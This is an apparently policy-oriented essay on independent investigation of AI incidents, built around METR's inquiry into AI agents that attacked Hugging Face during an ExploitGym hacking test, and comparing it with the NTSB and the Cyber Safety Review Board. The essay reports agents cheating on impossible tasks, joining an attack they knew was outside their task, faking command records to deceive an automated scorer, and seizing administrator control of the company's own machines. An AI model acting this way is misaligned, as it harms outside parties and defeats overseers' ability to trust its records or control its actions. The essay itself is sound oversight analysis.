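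The objection about secrets is stronger. An employee who reports an escape may have to describe the security flaw that allowed it, or how the company trains its models. At least some of the information at issue in OpenAI's October firings concerned the design of its infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report that Nolan cites. Limiting protection to reports made to government, as Bullock favors, addresses most of this problem. American law already shields people who disclose trade secrets confidentially to an official in order to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not clearly shield those who report a danger that involves no violation.

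However, officials may not understand what they receive, while outside evaluators often would. A reasonable compromise would be to protect employees' communications about an incident with any evaluator the company has brought in to investigate it. The evaluator could sign a confidentiality agreement that allowed it to alert a regulator. Such a rule would at least have made Korbak's position clearer.

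Companies also worry that people will stop writing things down if any message might reach a regulator. Managers might tell fewer people about incidents, which would lower n in the formula and exclude staff who could spot a pattern. This is a real drawback, and a halt rule would make it worse. But silence inside a company has other causes. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to Aschenbrenner's account in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the company said it would have given him only a warning if he had not sent the board a memo about security.

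Stubben and Welch (2020) examined nearly two million employee reports made through internal hotlines at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies with more internal reports later paid fewer and smaller government fines. Well-run companies may attract more reports, so this does not prove that the hotlines caused the difference. It does suggest that managers should worry more about getting few reports than getting many. Employees who get an answer inside the company have less reason to go outside it, and the two people who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring had first tried to get an answer internally.

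## Independent investigation of AI incidents

An employee who reports an incident can usually say what happened but may not know why, and without knowing the cause, a regulator cannot tell whether it will happen again. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the cause. The researchers depended on OpenAI for access and data, and the company could delete parts of what they wrote.

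### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. They planned to spend two days at the company's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes these terms and the findings.

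OpenAI chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions: which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, contributed. The investigators did not examine the message boards that agents had used since May, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own machines after 13 July, the company's safeguards or its response. The alert of 27 June fell within the period, but none of the questions covered OpenAI's decision to let the run continue.

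Six of the questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about ExploitGym. METR had also proposed asking how the misbehavior arose in training, but that was out of scope, so the investigators could look for a cause in the test but not in the training. A company that wanted to blame the test would have chosen the same questions, but there is no sign that OpenAI had this motive, and tracing the behavior back through training would have taken much longer than six days.

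### What the investigation added

The test did contribute to the incident. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to break into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the expected answers, but believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer they had not obtained properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this check. METR understood that OpenAI had never implemented it, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

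Other findings suggest that the models themselves were part of the problem. More than 90 percent of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack within hours, although they recognized that it was wrong and outside their task. At least 96 of about 1,300 agents' records contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes METR found were small trials meant to deceive the scorer, not people. A model that joins an attack because other agents are doing it may do the same in other work, so this finding matters more to a decision about a halt than a faulty test, which OpenAI can fix fairly easily.

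METR also checked whether it had seen enough of the relevant activity. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records that its own staff had selected, and later an overlapping set of 1,196 that matched a simple text search. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the main message board. The check meant they had to take less on trust from OpenAI, although OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the message board.

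The investigators could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the attackers, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent, for much of the reading. Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description. METR saw no specific case of the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A rival company's model would have been less likely to favor the attackers, but using one might have exposed OpenAI's secrets to a competitor.

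### The next invitation

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account. It withheld some context about how the main model was trained and used, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR stated at the top of the account that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

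METR's investigators knew that their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledged in a footnote that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

Any investigator who needs a company's consent faces this pressure. Suppose a developer gains B from inviting investigators, mostly in credibility, and that their findings add d to the chance of a halt costing H. If the developer cares only about money, it invites them when

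B > dH

If B is $50 million and H is $1 billion, a company gains from inviting investigators only if d is below 5 percent. Investigators who hope to be invited again therefore have a reason to keep d low. They could do so without writing anything false, by leaving out an inference or describing a failure in milder words. No automatic halt rule applied to OpenAI in 2026, so this pressure was probably modest. Such a rule would raise dH, the expected cost of a halt, and make companies more selective about which investigators they let in.

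Critics called the team too small and the scope too narrow, and objected to its reliance on a model involved in the attack. Some would not call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could redact the text, take credit for its openness, and refuse access next time. Before these criticisms appeared, METR had written in the same footnote that OpenAI had been forthcoming and that the exercise set "a strong precedent" for later investigations.

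The critics are right that METR depended on OpenAI, but they go too far in saying that OpenAI got good publicity without real scrutiny. METR found that OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' aim was mostly wrong, and it published evidence of tampering, which OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed. METR was also more independent than Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed the Cruise crash, because Cruise was the firm's client.

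The next case gives METR's reply some support. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged METR to investigate four incidents involving Anthropic's models, on broader terms. According to 93.5 The Lloyd, an American radio station, METR would have access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic had found three of the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test sessions. It found the fourth through a set of sessions that its first review had missed. A company can miss incidents even when it is looking for them, so investigators need to see more than the records it has flagged.

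### Compared with the National Transportation Safety Board

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want Congress to create a federal investigator, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, with power to compel documents and testimony. They said that, to their knowledge, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent" (quoted in Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*).

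| | METR at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | By consent | By law, with subpoenas |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates and agreed to the questions | The NTSB decides |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The NTSB decides, within legal limits |
| Manufacturer's role | Supplied the data and commented on drafts | Helps establish the facts, but not the probable cause |
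| Use in damages suits | No special limit | Courts cannot admit the NTSB's own report |
| Power to order a halt | None | None |

The NTSB has only about 400 staff, so it relies on manufacturers too. It makes the manufacturer a "party" to the investigation, usually alongside the airline and the unions, and each party lends technical experts. Parties cannot send lawyers or insurers. They may propose findings, but the NTSB's members vote on the cause. This arrangement is risky because a company facing lawsuits helps collect the evidence. Having several parties reduces the risk, because a pilots' union will object if a manufacturer blames the crew too readily. METR had no comparable party at OpenAI, although Hugging Face could have been one.

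A party to an NTSB investigation also gives up some control over the public account. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from an investigation after the company publicly blamed a driver who had died while using its Autopilot system, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. OpenAI accepted no such restriction and published its own account on the same day as METR published one. METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and had no mandate to check it.

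A subpoena cannot recover evidence that no longer exists. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the NTSB asked who had worked on the panel at the factory. Boeing could find no record of the work, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage. AI developers could lose evidence in the same way if the law does not specify which logs they must keep.

The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign legal liability, on the theory that people speak more freely if their answers will not be used to punish them. This protection is limited. The NTSB's report, including its finding of probable cause, is inadmissible in a suit for damages, but its investigators' factual reports can be admitted. Witnesses can still testify in court, the FAA can still penalize an airline, and prosecutors can still bring charges. A similar rule for AI would let engineers discuss what went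 wrong without the resulting report being used as evidence in a suit for damages, but speaking openly could still expose them or their employer to lawsuits, penalties or prosecution.

It would also do little to reduce the fear of a halt, because the regulator will read the report however the courts treat it. The timing of the halt matters more, because a developer gains from delay only while the model stays in use. But once the affected work has stopped, the developer may argue for whichever cause is quickest to fix, such as a faulty test, so investigators still need access to evidence about other possible causes.

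### A review board without legal protection

The Cyber Safety Review Board was the nearest American equivalent for computer security. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 with members from government and private companies. It could not issue subpoenas, so companies cooperated voluntarily.

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials, and the US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated. That September, Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. In its report, published that April, the board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

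Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate because the government was a victim and a major customer. A company with less to lose by refusing might have told the board nothing, and a halt rule would have given Microsoft more reason to refuse. The board also depended on the government. Biden's order had directed it to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers linked to Russia had broken into federal agencies, but it reviewed a different security flaw and never produced a full report on SolarWinds.

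In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the members of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating how a Chinese group had broken into American telephone companies. The dismissals ended that inquiry without any company having to discredit the board, which never published its findings.

Congress created the NTSB by statute, so a president cannot simply dismiss it. The statute also lets the president remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Even so, President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chairman in May 2025. The agency continued its investigations, but a statute probably cannot guarantee more than that.

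### What the proposals would change

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in July 2026, just before it went to OpenAI, METR asked companies to log incidents systematically and thoroughly investigate the worst, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The researchers would be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. Ideally, they could also repeat parts of the training without certain data to see whether the behavior disappeared. Companies can choose whether to adopt these measures.

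GovAI proposes compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would also have to plan repairs, regulators would check that they carried them out, and the lessons would be shared across the industry. The EU's reporting rules require neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons. But "sufficiently" could cause the same arguments as "serious" does in the EU AI Act, unless the investigating body chooses its own cases.

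At least two bills would create a standing body. A bill Senator Ed Markey introduced in September would set up a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies like OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill from November would create a review board for both cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series*). Either bill would give its board a statutory basis, which the Cyber Safety Review Board never had.

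Speed is a problem for all of these proposals. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and the NTSB usually needs a year or two. By then a developer might have retired the model. An investigating body could publish basic facts first, as the NTSB does in a preliminary report after about 30 days. METR did something similar at OpenAI, publishing 28 days after the agreement, but only by leaving out the questions about training.

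Few people have the expertise to investigate AI incidents, and many of them work for the developers or depend on them for access. METR's May 2026 study of four leading companies documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. One team would need about five years to investigate them all at six weeks each, so a public body would have to choose a few and borrow experts. Arnold and Llerena's proposal would let it work with groups like METR. A government could afford the $400,000 in computing, and paying for it would remove one favor that investigators now accept from the company they are investigating.

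Congress can already issue subpoenas, but its committees have few technical staff. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation of OpenAI and sent it 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats have also signaled they will investigate AI companies over hacks by their models, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws. Congressional hearings can force executives to answer in public, but committee staff are unlikely to read the records of 1,300 agents.

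Developers have a fair claim to keep trade secrets, and Arnold and Llerena would protect some confidential information by statute. But it matters who decides what to withhold. OpenAI redacted information about how the main model was trained, which could be important evidence about the cause. Under its rules, the NTSB can publish a company's trade secrets if public safety requires it, but the company can comment first. The same arrangement would suit AI, with an exception for details that would help somebody repeat an attack.

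The rules on preserving data that GovAI calls for would address a weakness in the evidence at OpenAI. The company copied the agents' main message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the machines that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. Most of the agents' records were also missing small pieces, partly because their software environments had reset. A developer should therefore keep a running copy of such logs somewhere its agents cannot reach, because if it starts copying only after an incident, the agents may already have changed the evidence.

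Arnold and Llerena would open an investigation only after a clear trigger and keep it "bound to the incident". This would protect developers from an open-ended search through their files. But if the investigating body defined the incident as only the days of the attack, it would miss the late May warnings, as METR had to. The investigation should also cover any earlier event that could help explain the incident.

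### Who decides on a halt during the inquiry

The NTSB cannot ground an aircraft; it can only recommend that the FAA do so, and the FAA can refuse. After the collision near Reagan National Airport in January 2025, the FAA restricted helicopter flights there within days. In March the NTSB urged a permanent ban on helicopters along part of the route when certain runways were in use, and the FAA agreed that month. Both agencies acted before the final report, which came out the following year. Because the FAA orders any halt, investigators don't have to defend one that they ordered before knowing the cause.

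None of the three plans from METR, GovAI and Arnold and Llerena depends on the investigators having the power to order a halt. The AI Kill Switch Act would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026). If Congress put a new review board in the same department, as Biden did with the last one, a developer would have good reason to treat every question from the board as the start of a shutdown. A separate agency would be better, with a right to make urgent recommendations that the department has to answer within days. (The FAA has 90 days to answer the NTSB, which would be far too long for a training run.)

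A halt limited to the affected activity could end once investigators had enough evidence that the repair worked, even if some questions about the cause remained. For OpenAI's agents in July, such a halt would have meant stopping the ExploitGym runs and restricting the models involved.

Such a halt should still let investigators run the model. OpenAI locked away its main model as a sensible precaution, but this kept METR from testing whether the agents would have attacked without the impossible tasks. A halt order could require the developer to preserve the model and let investigators run it on isolated machines, while barring the developer from using it for anything else.
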